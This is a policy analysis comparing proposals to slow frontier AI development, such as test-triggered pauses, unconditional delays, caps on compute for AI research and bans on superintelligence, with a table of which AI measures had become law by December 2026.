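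Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that both detecting the danger and then stopping would probably fail in practice. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests that might trigger a pause. The tests also miss some dangers, since a thief could steal a company's training methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built one.

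Westover also argues that other countries and companies have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that stops now shows that it is serious by accepting a real loss. Westover adds that a pause triggered by a test could begin with little warning and leave diplomats too little time to negotiate. The record of company policies gives the argument some support, since Anthropic removed its promise to pause training before the promise had ever stopped a model.

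Westover thinks the best system would be a competent organisation that kept deciding how much AI research was wise, but doubts that people could agree on one or write it into law. As stopgaps, Westover suggests rules that need much less judgement, such as a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research. Supporters of adaptive oversight can agree with this ideal and still ask how a government too weak to run such an organisation could enforce the ban.

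Some people also object to stopping early. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that a country might halt and later have to resume from a worse position. If American companies were six months ahead of China's and stopped for a year while China's carried on, they would restart six months behind. Westover replies that the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American work and would slow too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

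Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's approach misjudges the situation. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. Even if Anthropic waited 14 days for each of the next six generations of models, the delay would total only 12 weeks. The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time.

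Even an unconditional pause has to specify what stops, and a pause that is easy to check can still achieve very little. Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of its next model is an example. Lifland estimates that such a delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days if research continued, but considers this figure slightly too low. Engineers can use the time to improve their methods and then train a better model. A ban on large training runs would have a similar weakness unless it also limited research.

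*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research directly, by letting companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computation for work that makes models more capable. Independent auditors would check compliance. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computation on such work and 19 per cent on serving customers. It could move most of the computation above the limit to serving customers and safety research, so it would keep earning money from its chips. Auditors would still have to decide how to classify research that makes a model both safer and more useful.

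Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast self-improvement, by about a year. The delay might not last longer because the cap rises with a company's total computation. By a rough calculation, if that total grows fourfold in a year, 15 per cent of the new total equals 60 per cent of the old one, which is almost what the company was using for this research before the cap. Westover mentions a limit fixed at 10 per cent of the computation used at the end of 2026, which would not rise as companies bought more chips.

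elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge such a cap to be about as good as a rule that companies use only older models for research, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress at once and the age rule has more effect later. So even people who want plain limits can end up wanting more than one.

### Which proposals have become law

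| Measure | Result by December 2026 | How simple it is | Burden on leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Enacted, with some duties postponed | Some short bans and a compute threshold inside a long law full of judgement | Heavy |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Numerical triggers, then judgement about safety | Fairly heavy |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Enacted | Numerical triggers, then safety plans that companies write | Light |
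| New York's RAISE Act (2026) | Enacted | Similar to SB 53 | Light |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Enacted | Platforms must remove a reported intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours | Very light |
| British offence of creating intimate deepfakes (2025) | Enacted | A ban that depends mostly on consent | Very light |
| Illinois ban on therapy by AI (2025) | Enacted | A short ban, with exceptions for office work | Very light |
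| US freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Passed the House, then removed by the Senate | Very simple | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Introduced | A short headline, vague definitions and a new agency | Extremely heavy |
| Amodei's plan (2026) | An outline with no bill | One number and a lot of judgement | Heavy |

The table leaves out President Biden's executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, and Illinois's law on frontier models. Britain has no general AI safety law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers in both Britain and the United States had proposed a ban, but neither country has enacted one.

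The proposed broad bans have drawn coverage from national magazines and support from some politicians, but none has become law. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urged Burnham's government to take up the cause internationally. Amodei's more complicated plan has not done better. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Both proposals were also very new in December. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to a much weaker law.

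Simple bans have passed where the target was narrow and familiar. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which covers fake intimate images, by 409 votes to 2. Legislators already knew what these images were and why they hurt people, and no leading AI company's business depended on making them. The EU AI Act also bans several specific practices, such as indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. For frontier models, legislators have used a simple numerical threshold to decide which companies the law covers and asked those companies for plans and reports.

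Whether an AI measure becomes law seems to depend more on how much it would burden developers than on how simple it is. A strict, simple ban has not passed, and neither has Amodei's strict, complicated plan. SB 1047 was vetoed, but its lighter successor became law. The EU AI Act is an exception because it passed despite being both demanding and complicated, although legislators have since postponed many of its duties. The proposed freeze on state AI laws is also an exception. It was simple and would have placed no burden on developers, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025. Ten measures are too few to settle the question, especially as they came before different legislatures in different years.

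The dispute over state laws has continued, partly because both sides can claim to want simplicity. A company may find one long federal law easier to follow than 50 short, conflicting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state laws for three years, and reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI. In October, Londono (2026) assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and argued that such a law should replace state rules because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

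Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that compliance with a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Courts would still ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. This short, flexible standard would remain alongside the detailed requirements, so courts could hold a company liable for carelessness even if it had met all of them.

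The Sanders and Casar bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar told an interviewer in November that the narrower bill against self-improvement should be a priority for the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. The narrower bill would drop much of what people object to, including the new cabinet department. Its drafters would still have to decide whether it covers an engineer who asks a coding agent to speed up a training program.
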